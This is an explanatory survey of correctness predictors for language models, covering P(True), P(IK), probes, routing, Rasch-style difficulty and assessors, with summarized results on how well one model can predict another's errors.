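# Correctness predictors trained on the answers of many language models

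## What a correctness predictor is and what it can learn from

A correctness predictor is a system that estimates the probability that a language model's answer to a question is right. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their wrong answers in much the same fluent prose as their right ones, and a reader who cannot check an answer has little else to judge it by. A correctness predictor adds a number between 0 and 1. Its task is to estimate

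P(correct | question, answer, target model),

where the target model is the model that wrote the answer. The predictor may run on the target model itself, on a different language model, or on something much smaller. Researchers also build predictors that work from the question alone, before the target model has answered. These go by the name of assessors.

Much of the current work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study of models of up to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at the AI company Anthropic. It defined two quantities that are still in use. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct. The researchers measured it by showing the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer was true, and reading off the probability of a yes. P(IK), for "I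 know", is the probability that the model will answer correctly, estimated before there is any answer. To estimate it, the researchers added a small classification layer to the model and trained both on a record of which questions the model had got right. A probe is a similar method that needs less computation. It is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden states (the numbers the model computes internally while it reads or writes) as input and leaves the model unchanged.

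P(True), P(IK) and probes all start from the target model's own workings. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) instead trained one predictor on the graded answers of eight models, and it mostly beat predictors trained on one model's answers each. Whether this means that a model has no special insight into its own mistakes depends on what the pooled predictor learned, and there are more possibilities than are usually considered.

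A system can use the predicted probability to abstain, which means declining to answer when the probability falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the share of questions that get an answer and, if the predictor is any good, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to do this unaided, picking an option only if they were more than T% confident and otherwise asking for help. The instruction written for OpenAI's GPT-4o barely worked on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. With a separate predictor, ordinary program code compares the probability with the threshold.

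A correctness predictor can also be used to pass a question to a different model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) distinguishes routing, which picks one model for each question, from cascading, which tries a cheap model first and moves to a stronger one if the first answer seems poor. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used probes to route competition mathematics problems and matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

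A correctness predictor can also simply flag answers that are likely to be wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models with 90% accuracy are very different products if one of them flags the 10% of its answers that are doubtful. They looked through the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no figures on whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy.

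### Ranking and calibration

Two measures recur throughout this literature. AUROC (sometimes just AUC) is the chance that a predictor scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between predicted probability and the observed share of right answers. To compute it, one sorts the N predictions into bins by their value and takes

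ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, acc(b) the share of them that were right and conf(b) their average predicted probability.

A predictor can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose seven of ten answers are right. Predictor A outputs 0.70 for every answer. Its ECE is 0 because 70% of the answers are right, and its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't distinguish between answers. Predictor B outputs 0.95 for each right answer and 0.91 for each wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. But its average output is 0.94, which gives an ECE of 0.24 if all ten predictions share a bin. If 0.95 and 0.91 fall in separate bins, the ECE is 0.31. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense criticize this sensitivity to binning. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, is meant to capture both ranking and calibration. Lower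 is better, and A scores better here, with 0.21 against B's 0.25.

Real predictors can also do well on one measure and poorly on the other. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, P(True) had a low ECE of 0.042 on the answers of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, but a weak AUROC of 0.643. On the answers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was much better, at 0.807, but its ECE was worse, at 0.219.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores what the numbers mean. But there is a fair case that poor ranking is the worse failing, because it can't be fixed by relabelling the scores. Predictor A has this problem, while B only needs 0.95 to be read as "right" and 0.91 as "wrong", which a modest sample of graded answers is enough to establish. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give an extreme example of a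 repairable case. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time and scored exactly 50%, since half of the conclusions were valid. Yet the margin between its internal scores for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off, a single number fitted on other problems, raised accuracy to 81%.

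A correctness predictor's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 78.8% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, and P(True) classified 78.9% of its answers correctly. A predictor that labeled every answer correct would have done about as well.

### Four sources of signal

Some questions are hard for nearly every model. A predictor that learns to recognize this shared difficulty can do well on any target model without learning anything specific to it. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, since two models that were each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors,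 would still agree on 58%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides better evidence by measuring how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It finds substantial agreement, which is higher still when both models are accurate. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

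Human judgement is a poor guide to shared difficulty, which is how hard a problem is for models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of models and compared it with measures such as school grade and expert ratings. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps a problem needs correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another.

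A predictor model may also have learned the right answer to the question. If the question asks for the capital of Australia and the target model wrote "Sydney", a predictor model that has learned that the capital is Canberra can classify the answer as wrong without any information about the target model. This knowledge helps only when the input includes the target model's answer, and it gives strong predictor models an advantage over weak ones, whatever the target model.

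The wording of a response also helps predict whether it is correct. Xiao and colleagues contrast the hedged "I believe the answer is 4" with a bare "4". Other features of the text can be stronger cues than hedging. Villuri and colleagues had small models write out logical conclusions, then predicted correctness from ten visible features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness. These features reached an AUROC of 0.947 for a 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, while probes on the same model's hidden states reached 0.818. The text features worked well because these models failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which is easy to see in the text.

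The rest depends on the target model's particular strengths and gaps. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. In one extreme case, on a task with yes-or-no answers, a model called BgGPT got all 122 questions right whose correct answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose correct answer was "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did exactly the reverse. For these two models on this task, the model's name and the correct answer fully determine whether the model is right, so a question's general difficulty adds no information.

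Xiao and colleagues try to separate the sources by withholding inputs. They train predictors for P(c), P(c | question), P(c | question, answer) and P(c | question, answer, full response), where c stands for "correct" and the answer is only the chosen option letter. The gain from adding the question reflects how the target model's accuracy varies across kinds of question, which depends on both the difficulty shared across models and the target model's own strengths and weaknesses. The gain from adding the letter reflects the predictor model's knowledge of the subject, and the gain from adding the full response reflects phrasing. The separation is imperfect because a full response also contains reasoning that a knowledgeable predictor model can check.

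A correctness predictor could succeed entirely by grading answers or by detecting unfinished sentences. These possibilities are left out when the debate is framed, as it often is, as a choice between a model having knowledge of itself and predictors merely detecting hard questions. Failures can also be specific to one model without involving self-knowledge, as BgGPT's are.

### The Rasch model and what it leaves out

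Test theory, the statistics behind standardized examinations, has a simple way to write down the idea of shared difficulty. In the Rasch model, published by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch in 1960, the probability that model m answers question q correctly is

P = σ(θ_m − b_q), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θ_m is the ability of the model and b_q the difficulty of the question, both on one scale. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Two models and two questions give four probabilities:

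| | Question with b = 0 | Question with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with θ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Model with θ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The models differ in every cell, but both do better on the question with b = 0. Under the Rasch model, all language models share one ordering of questions from easiest to hardest. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictor's scores, so a predictor that outputs only difficulty, without knowing which model it is judging, gets the best AUROC possible from the question alone for both models. That AUROC can still be well below 1, because chance also affects whether a model answers correctly. On a test made up half of each question, it is 0.73 for the stronger model and 0.72 for the weaker one. Only a predictor that also takes the answer as input can do better, by using its own knowledge or the answer's wording.

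A model's ability affects how well a predictor is calibrated for it. Suppose a predictor applies the stronger model's probabilities to the weaker model, giving 0.73 and 0.27 where the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.12. Its AUROC does not change, but its ECE is 0.19.

How close are language models to a Rasch world? Close enough for the model to be useful. Kordi and colleagues used it for their difficulty estimates, and the accuracy of newer Qwen3 models, which had played no part in the fitting, still fell steadily as estimated difficulty rose. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, fitted it to 20 models, GPT-5 among them, on 100 medical questions, and 90 of the questions met the usual standard of fit. (They ran each model with five styles of prompt and counted every combination as a separate examinee, so the sample is less varied than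 it sounds.)

A tolerable fit on average leaves plenty of room for exceptions. Two of the models that Luo and colleagues examined, one a variant of Phi-3-mini and the other a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761. In Rasch terms they are all but the same model. Yet on 2,158 questions, more than a third, one was right and the other wrong. Luck would produce some of that. To allow for the part that isn't luck, one adds a term for each pairing of model and question:

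P = σ(θ_m − b_q + δ_mq).

If the weaker model in the table had trained on a text that covers the harder question, its δ for that question might be 3. Its probability of answering correctly would then rise from 0.12 to 0.73, above its 0.50 on the easier question. The models would no longer share an ordering of the questions, and a predictor that outputs only difficulty would rank this model's answers in the wrong order.

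If δ could take any value for each pairing of model and question, the formula could fit any data, so a usable version has to restrict δ. Luo and colleagues place models and questions as points on a two-dimensional map, where a greater distance between a model and a question lowers the probability of a right answer. In a test on 100 models, they added the map to a simpler fit that already allowed each model its own effect for every combination of task and correct answer. This lowered the log loss on answers left out of the fitting from 0.3538 to 0.3320. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks. The improvement shows that δ has predictable structure, at least for models and questions that already have some results on record.

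Routing results are a second, more practical sign that δ is not zero everywhere. If it were, as the Rasch model assumes, the model with the highest θ would be the best choice for every question, and routing could save money but never improve on that model's accuracy. Moslem and Kelleher conclude from their survey that well-designed routers can outperform the strongest model in the pool.

A claim that a model has self-knowledge is a claim that it can predict δ, the part of its results that its ability and the shared difficulty of the questions, b, don't explain. A model whose confidence tracks b will get a good AUROC on its own answers, but it would also get a good one on most other models' answers. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged in a 2022 footnote that their P(IK) classifier might be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

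A common extension of the Rasch model lets some questions separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. The same questions can then rank differently in difficulty for two models of different ability, even if neither model has individual quirks. Fitting the plain Rasch model to such data puts this difference in δ. Evidence for self-knowledge is therefore clearer when the compared models are about equally able.

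### Internals and answer history

Predicting δ successfully does not establish self-knowledge, because δ can be learned from outside the model. A few dozen graded answers are enough to discover that BgGPT fails whenever the answer is "No", without access to its hidden states. Access to a model's hidden states and access to its graded answers are easy to confuse.

Access to internals means access to what the target model computes. The hidden states hold the most information about this, the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs hold less, and the finished text holds the least. Villuri and colleagues compared all three on their verification task. For Qwen3-0.6B, a probe on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.964, against 0.887 for the output scores and 0.5 for the bare answers. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the gap between hidden states and output scores was smaller,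 at 0.989 against 0.980.

Access to answer history means having a record of questions, the model's answers to them, and whether each answer was right. Anyone who can query a model and grade the results can compile one. The main types of predictor combine the two kinds of access differently:

| Predictor | Uses the target model's internals | Graded answers it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) from the target model, untrained | Yes | None |
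| P(IK), or a probe on the target model | Yes | The target model's |
| Specific correctness model built on another model | No | The target model's |
| Generalized correctness model | No, except for the model it is built on | Several models', pooled |

A specific correctness model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on the answer history of one target model, while a generalized correctness model is fine-tuned on the pooled histories of several. A probe takes hidden states as input, but it learns to interpret them from graded answers, so its success is never due to internals alone. Privileged access means information about a model's correctness that the model has and an outside observer cannot get. A test for it has to hold the history fixed and vary only the internals.

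A pooled predictor does without the internals of nearly all its target models and learns from their combined histories. With eight models, each question has eight graded answers instead of one, which makes the estimate of b much steadier. Mixing the histories makes δ harder to estimate because one model may be weak where another is strong, and the predictor can tell them apart only if something in its input identifies the target model. Xiao and colleagues include the model's name in the prompt for this reason. A pooled predictor can therefore beat one trained on a single model by estimating b better, even if the target model's hidden states contain information about δ that neither predictor uses.

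## Using one model to predict another model's errors

If a model's hidden states contain information about δ that an outside observer cannot get, a predictor built on the target model should outperform one built on a different model. Researchers have been making this comparison since 2022, at first as a side question in work on calibration. Some used a second model as the predictor, while others trained a predictor on one model's answers and applied it to another's.

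### Two models with different training data

Kadavath and colleagues wanted to know whether P(IK) followed a model's own knowledge or the general difficulty of questions. To train P(IK), they had a model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness so that the answers could differ. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The model and its added layer learned to predict these labels from the hidden state at the end of the question, so in effect the layer learned how often the model answered correctly, here two thirds of the time. On new questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, the classifier for the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864.

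A model could get such a score just by learning which trivia is obscure. So the researchers took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture and different training text. One had gone through a high-quality dataset four times. The other had gone through it once, mixed with a larger amount of poorer text from the web. Each model learned P(IK) from its own graded answers. The two models were right and wrong on many of the same questions, so the comparison focused on those that only one of them got right, 650 for A and 826 for B:

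| Which model answered correctly | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| A but not B | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| B but not A | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model had a higher average P(IK) on the group of questions that it could answer itself. If P(IK) tracked only shared difficulty, both models would have had their higher average on the same group. The effect is small: A's averages differ by 0.055 and B's by 0.068.

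Even this small effect may not come from the hidden states. Each model had trained on its own answer history, and any model trained on A's history could learn which subjects A is weak in. To separate the effect of the starting model from that of the history, Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier for every combination of the two. For A's answers, the starting model made almost no difference, with an AUROC of 0.8633 starting from A and 0.8631 starting from B. For B's answers, the AUROC was 0.8717 starting from B and 0.8460 starting from A. B may just be the better starting model. If its advantage is the same for both histories, averaging the two gaps cancels it and leaves about 0.013 in favor of self-prediction, where a model predicts its own correctness. The researchers called the results mixed but encouraging, which seems about right given that they come from one pair of models, with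 a single figure per combination.

Their work with P(True), where the predictor model sees an answer, suggests the opposite. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. A model's own answers are harder to judge, perhaps because it writes answers that it already rates as plausible.

### Borrowed confidence

In November 2023, users of two of the strongest models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.3, could not see the probabilities behind the models' words. They could ask for a stated confidence, but GPT-4 gave 0.9 half the time and used only eight different values across 12 sets of questions. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, instead gave the same question to Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and used the probability of Llama's own choice as the confidence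 in GPT-4's answer. This score doesn't depend on which answer GPT-4 gave, so if Llama gives option B a probability of 0.95 and GPT-4 has picked C, the confidence in C is 0.95.

The AUC in these results is the accuracy a model would have if it answered only the questions with the highest confidence, averaged over every possible cut-off. Random confidence scores therefore get an AUC equal to the model's accuracy on all the questions, which was 73.5% for GPT-4. This AUC is a different measure from AUROC.

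| Target model | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, Llama 2's probability | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, Llama 2's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.590 | 0.719 | 0.514 | 0.708 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.735 | 0.763 | 0.637 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4 | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.646 | 0.657 |

The large gain for GPT-3.5 mostly reflects how poor its stated confidence was. For GPT-4, Llama's probabilities barely improved the ranking of right over wrong answers, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, they lowered the AUC from 0.889 to 0.866. The comparison is also weak evidence about self-knowledge, because GPT-4's own probabilities, the natural baseline, were unavailable.

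Shrivastava and colleagues also ranked answers by GPT-4's stated confidence and used Llama's probabilities only to break ties. This raised GPT-4's AUROC to 0.692, higher than with either source alone, so GPT-4's coarse confidence scores contained some information that Llama's probabilities lacked.

The researchers attribute the usefulness of Llama's confidence for GPT-4 to a correlation between the models' results. GPT-4's correctness across questions had a correlation of 0.39 with that of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.19 with that of the 13-billion version, whose confidence was also a weaker substitute for GPT-4's. They explain that Llama's confidence can reflect a question's difficulty even when Llama cannot answer it. Few other explanations are possible, because a score computed without GPT-4's answer can carry information only about the question. The same Llama probabilities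 had an AUROC of 0.738 on Llama's own answers, and the figure fell steadily from GPT-3.5 to Claude to GPT-4.

### Predictors that read the answer

A predictor that also receives the target model's answer has more information. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to predict whether an answer was correct. They used about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets, though a thousand would have worked nearly as well. They also tested the models on each other's answers, and Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers with a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B itself did.

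Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with the view of Kadavath and colleagues that predicting correctness has to do with self-knowledge. They conclude that a capable model can learn to predict another model's correctness without any knowledge of its internals, which follows from their results. They also conclude that what the predictors learn is probably not specific to a model, but the evidence for this is weaker because Mistral 7B was the stronger of the two models, at least at programming. It solved 27.4% of a set of easy coding problems, against 3.2% for LLaMA-2 7B. A stronger model recognizes more wrong answers, and that could outweigh any advantage LLaMA-2 has in judging its own answers.

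One experiment tested what the predictors had learned. The researchers kept the record of which questions the target model got right, but replaced all its answers in the training data with wrong ones. A predictor trained on this data can learn which kinds of question the model fails on, but not how right answers differ from wrong ones. It did about as well as a probe on the model's hidden states, but clearly worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. So the predictor trained on real answers used both the difficulty of the question and how well the answer fit it.

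In the second, they replaced the target model's hidden states with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate, general-purpose program computes from a text to represent its meaning. A classifier on these embeddings performed as well as the probe, which weakens the case for treating a successful probe as evidence of self-knowledge. But the probe used only the model's last layer, so it could have missed information in earlier layers.

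Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, relied even less on the target model. Their method, APRICOT, trains a small text classifier on the question and the target model's written answer. For training labels, they grouped similar questions by their embeddings and gave each question the share of its group that the target model had answered correctly. Right and wrong answers within a group therefore have the same label, so the classifier learns mainly how well the target model does on that type of question.

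This was enough to beat the target models' own probabilities. On TriviaQA, APRICOT had an AUROC of 0.83 for Vicuna 7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, compared with 0.79 for the probability Vicuna gave to its answer. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.72 and 0.69. The lead was wider on questions about a supplied passage, with 0.82 against 0.69 for Vicuna and 0.81 against 0.70 for GPT-3.5. On TriviaQA, the group labels also worked better than plain labels of right and wrong, which gave 0.81 for Vicuna and 0.65 for GPT-3.5. APRICOT was not always the best calibrated, since GPT-3.5's stated percentages had a lower ECE on TriviaQA (0.01 against 0.06), though their AUROC was only 0.63.

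When Ulmer and colleagues gave the classifier only the question, it still performed fairly well, and adding the answer helped. This performance can't be attributed entirely to shared difficulty, because the labels came from one target model's results. If Vicuna is unusually bad at questions about opera, for example, APRICOT can learn that too. Weaknesses tied to a question's subject are the part of δ that another model can most easily learn from an answer history.

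### Errors that a model repeats every time

Transfer between models would be of limited use if all models failed on the same questions in the same way. Work from 2025 examined a kind of error where a second model helps because it fails differently.

Many methods for catching errors have a model answer the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. These methods cannot catch an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (*Too Consistent to Detect*, 2025) define a self-consistent error as one where the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 further answers, drawn with some randomness, all match it in meaning. They counted these errors in open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, but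 self-consistent errors did not, and in some cases they became slightly more common.

The usual detectors did badly on self-consistent errors, where a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer when sampled. Semantic entropy, a standard method, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. On SciQ answers by Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.882 when the wrong answers varied and 0.461, worse than guessing, when they were self-consistent. The AUROC of a probe on the model's hidden states fell less, from 0.925 to 0.792. When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, its hidden states also seem to be more like those for a right answer.

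Tan and colleagues then brought in a second model, the verifier. The verifier reads the question and the target model's answer, and a second probe estimates from the verifier's hidden states whether the answer is wrong. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes,

score = (1 − λ) · s_target + λ · s_verifier,

where λ is the weight that works best on a separate set of questions. Across four target models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.015 to 0.082, with an average of 0.057. The average gain on varying errors was half that. When the probes had trained on one dataset and the test came from the other, the average gain on self-consistent errors was larger still, at 0.079.

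The method depends on the two models being wrong about different things. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This result and the finding that two models which are both wrong often give the same wrong answer can both hold, because that finding covers only questions that both models get wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, and Llama, which is five times as large, will have answered many of those questions correctly.

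A test on one target model, Qwen2.5-7B, and its self-consistent errors on SciQ shows how much the verifier's size and origin matter. The probe on Qwen2.5-7B alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Best weight on the verifier (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
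| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The small verifiers were slightly worse than the target model's own probe, but combining the two improved on that probe alone, as one would expect if they make different errors. The large verifiers were better on their own, presumably because they have more scientific knowledge. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight on the target model's own probe was zero, so for this model and dataset, Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states added nothing useful to the predictions from a model ten times its size that had read the answer. This is some evidence against privileged access, though a verifier of equal ability would make a fairer test. With Llama 3.2 3B, the closest to that here, the best weight on the target's probe was one half.

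The verifiers help because they don't share the target model's mistakes. Llama 2 helped predict GPT-4's errors because the two models found the same questions hard, but shared difficulty cannot explain the verifiers' gains. A verifier that only recognized hard questions would add little on questions that only the target model gets wrong. A verifier also has to see the target's answer to contradict it.

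### Moving detectors to new models

Two studies from 2026 tested how well a trained detector works on a model whose answers were not in its training data. Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, trained a small network to mark the words in a response that a source document doesn't support. The responses came from six models from 2023, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The detector works without access to these models, using features such as whether a word occurs in the source, whether the sentence contradicts the source, and how unlikely the word is according to a small outside language model.

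The detector's AUC (here the same as AUROC) was 0.840 with all six models in the training data. Itkin then trained on five models and tested on the sixth, for each model in turn, and the mean AUC fell to 0.808. The AUC was lowest for GPT-4, at 0.781, and highest for the largest Llama, at 0.829. The Llama result is slightly inflated because two smaller Llamas stayed in the training data. The small overall drop is unsurprising, since comparing a text with its source doesn't require knowing who wrote it. Predicting whether a whole answer to a trivia question is correct is a different problem, because there is no source to check.

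The second study, *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026), is closer to that problem. It presents GURI, a detector that receives the ten most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) at each step of a model's writing, along with their probabilities and a fixed code for each token. The codes matter because a model split between "big" and "small" is less certain about the facts than one split between "big" and "huge", even if the probabilities are identical.

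The researchers trained GURI on one model's answers to one dataset and applied it elsewhere without further training. The models were Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B. Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, contain bare questions, and the third, NQ-WC, supplies a passage with each question. For comparison they used the target model's own confidence, a simple summary of the probabilities of the words it wrote. Averaging their individual scores for the first two rows gives this picture:

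| What changes between training and test | Number of tests | GURI's mean AUROC | Target's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 | 0.799 | 0.602 |
| Model | 18 | 0.692 | 0.602 |
| Dataset, between TriviaQA and HotpotQA | 6 | 0.733 | 0.623 |
| Model and dataset, between TriviaQA and HotpotQA | 12 | 0.621 | 0.623 |
| Dataset, to or from NQ-WC | 12 | 0.529 | 0.591 |
| Model and dataset, to or from NQ-WC | 24 | 0.510 | 0.591 |

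When only the model changed, GURI beat the target's own confidence in 17 of 18 tests, while a version that received probabilities without token codes did so in 7. But moving to a new model removed about half of GURI's lead over the simple baseline, and changing the dataset as well removed the rest. GURI fell behind when the dataset changed to or from NQ-WC, whether or not the model also changed. When both the model and the kind of question were new, the model's raw probabilities worked better than GURI on average.

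The one failure among the 18 came when GURI was trained on Ministral's answers to HotpotQA and tested on Llama's. Its AUROC was 0.497, no better than guessing. The opposite direction gave 0.689, and training on Ministral and testing on Llama gave 0.731 on TriviaQA. Goldshtein and colleagues ruled out a loading error in the token codes and found no explanation.

In GURI's transfers, unlike the earlier ones, the detector still receives the target model's own probabilities, and only the rule for interpreting them comes from other models. The token codes let the detector tell which words a model was considering, so it may also have learned to recognize phrases of refusal, which would carry over to other models quite well. An answer was graded as correct if it contained the reference answer as a string of text, so a refusal normally counted as an error. The study doesn't separate recognizing refusals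 from detecting doubt about facts.

### What a successful transfer leaves open

Suppose a predictor trained on model A's answers has an AUROC of 0.75 on model B's. This score could come from questions that are hard for both models, knowledge of the subject, the wording of the answers, or an unusual weakness that both models have because they learned from much the same text. The score shows that A and B share a signal that predicts errors, but it doesn't show which of these explains it.

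To find out what signal a predictor relies on, researchers have to change what it can use. Shrivastava and colleagues did this unintentionally, with a score that ignores the target model's answer, and Kapoor and colleagues did it deliberately, by swapping in wrong answers. Training on many models at once is another such change, since it makes the part of difficulty that models share easier to learn.

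A successful transfer also doesn't rule out privileged access. B's hidden states may contain information about B's errors that the predictor from A lacks, but the predictor from A may still be more accurate because it runs on a stronger model or was trained on more graded answers. In addition to a fixed answer history, a test of privileged access therefore needs predictors of similar ability and questions on which shared difficulty doesn't help predict errors. An early attempt to find such questions selected 1,476 trivia questions that only one of two models answered correctly.

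## Assessors that see only the question

An assessor is given only the question, so it can't check the target model's answer or use the answer's wording as a cue. If it still predicts correctness, it has learned how hard questions are for models in general, or what kinds of question the target model is good at.

*100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by José Hernández-Orallo, Wout Schellaert and Fernando Martínez-Plumed, who proposed training an assessor on an AI system's result on each test question. Developers usually report the average of these results. Lexin Zhou and four coauthors applied the idea to language models, also in 2022. On some tasks, a small assessor could predict almost half of a much larger model's failures in advance, so the large model didn't have to be run on those questions.

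### Describing a new model by a hundred answers

An assessor built for one model, called a specific assessor, needs a large set of graded answers from that model, and each new version needs a new set. To reuse the results of older models, Pacchiardi and colleagues built a generic assessor, which takes descriptions of both the model and the question as input.

The procedure starts from questions that many older models have already answered. From these, the researchers choose 100 reference questions. Each older model's results on them form a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and this list g(m) serves as the description of model m. For every pairing of an older model with a training question q, they join g(m) to a numerical description of the question, f(q), and train a classifier h on whether the model got the question right:

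P(correct) = h(g(m), f(q)).

To predict a new model's results, they run it on the 100 reference questions, join the resulting list to the description of any other question, and apply h. They don't have to run the model on that question or know its right answer.

The researchers tested this on two collections. KindsOfReasoning has 37,529 questions from 22 datasets, with answers from 14 OpenAI models. The classifier learned from models up to GPT-3.5, and the test used four versions of GPT-4. The other collection, a part of the benchmark HELM-Lite, has 4,285 questions and 30 models. There the test used Claude and Llama models, and the training data contained no model from Anthropic or Meta. The generic assessor had three competitors, which differ in what they learn from (the count in the first row is for KindsOfReasoning):

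| Assessor | Graded answers from the new model | Trains on older models' results |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 26,270 | No |
| Generic | 100 | Yes |
| Reference only | 100 | No |
| Pooled, ignoring which model answers | 0 | Yes |

When the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, the specific assessor always had the highest AUROC, but its lead over the generic assessor was generally small. The generic assessor matched or beat the other two in almost every case.

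The pooled assessor can learn only shared difficulty, because nothing in its input identifies the model. The generic assessor's results therefore suggest that 100 answers add useful information about the new model, and the specific assessor's small lead suggests that another 26,000 add little more. The 100 answers may not reveal the model's particular strengths, however. They are enough to estimate its overall accuracy to within about ten percentage points, but they include, on average, fewer than five from each of the 22 datasets. On KindsOfReasoning, the new models were also more capable than the ones in the training data, and the order of difficulty can differ between weak and strong models. Just knowing that a model is strong could therefore improve an assessor's ranking of the questions.

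The specific assessor received each question only as an embedding. Its lead may also be small because the embedding holds too little detail to show where one model differs from another, however many graded answers are available.

The researchers also withheld some kinds of question from training, such as arithmetic or causal reasoning, and tested the assessors on those. Performance generally fell, and even the specific assessor did poorly on some of these tests. In four of the seven tests, the generic assessor did worse than the pooled one, the reference-only one or both. Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the training questions. They also suggest that language models may be inherently hard to predict on unfamiliar material. A failure of embeddings is weak evidence for that, because a better description of the questions might improve the predictions.

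### Looking up similar questions

Nearest-neighbour lookup is a simpler way to use past results. It finds the past questions most similar to a new one and picks the model that answered the most of them correctly. This requires a measure of similarity but no trained predictor.

The generic assessor includes a learned method similar to this one. Pacchiardi and colleagues tried describing a question by its embedding and by its similarities to the 100 reference questions. In some versions they also multiplied each similarity by the model's result on that reference question (1 if correct, 0 if not), so that the classifier could directly use the question's similarity to those the model had answered correctly. For each of nine test conditions, they chose the combination of settings that performed best on models set aside for this purpose. The chosen combination used similarities in seven conditions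 and the raw embedding in two.

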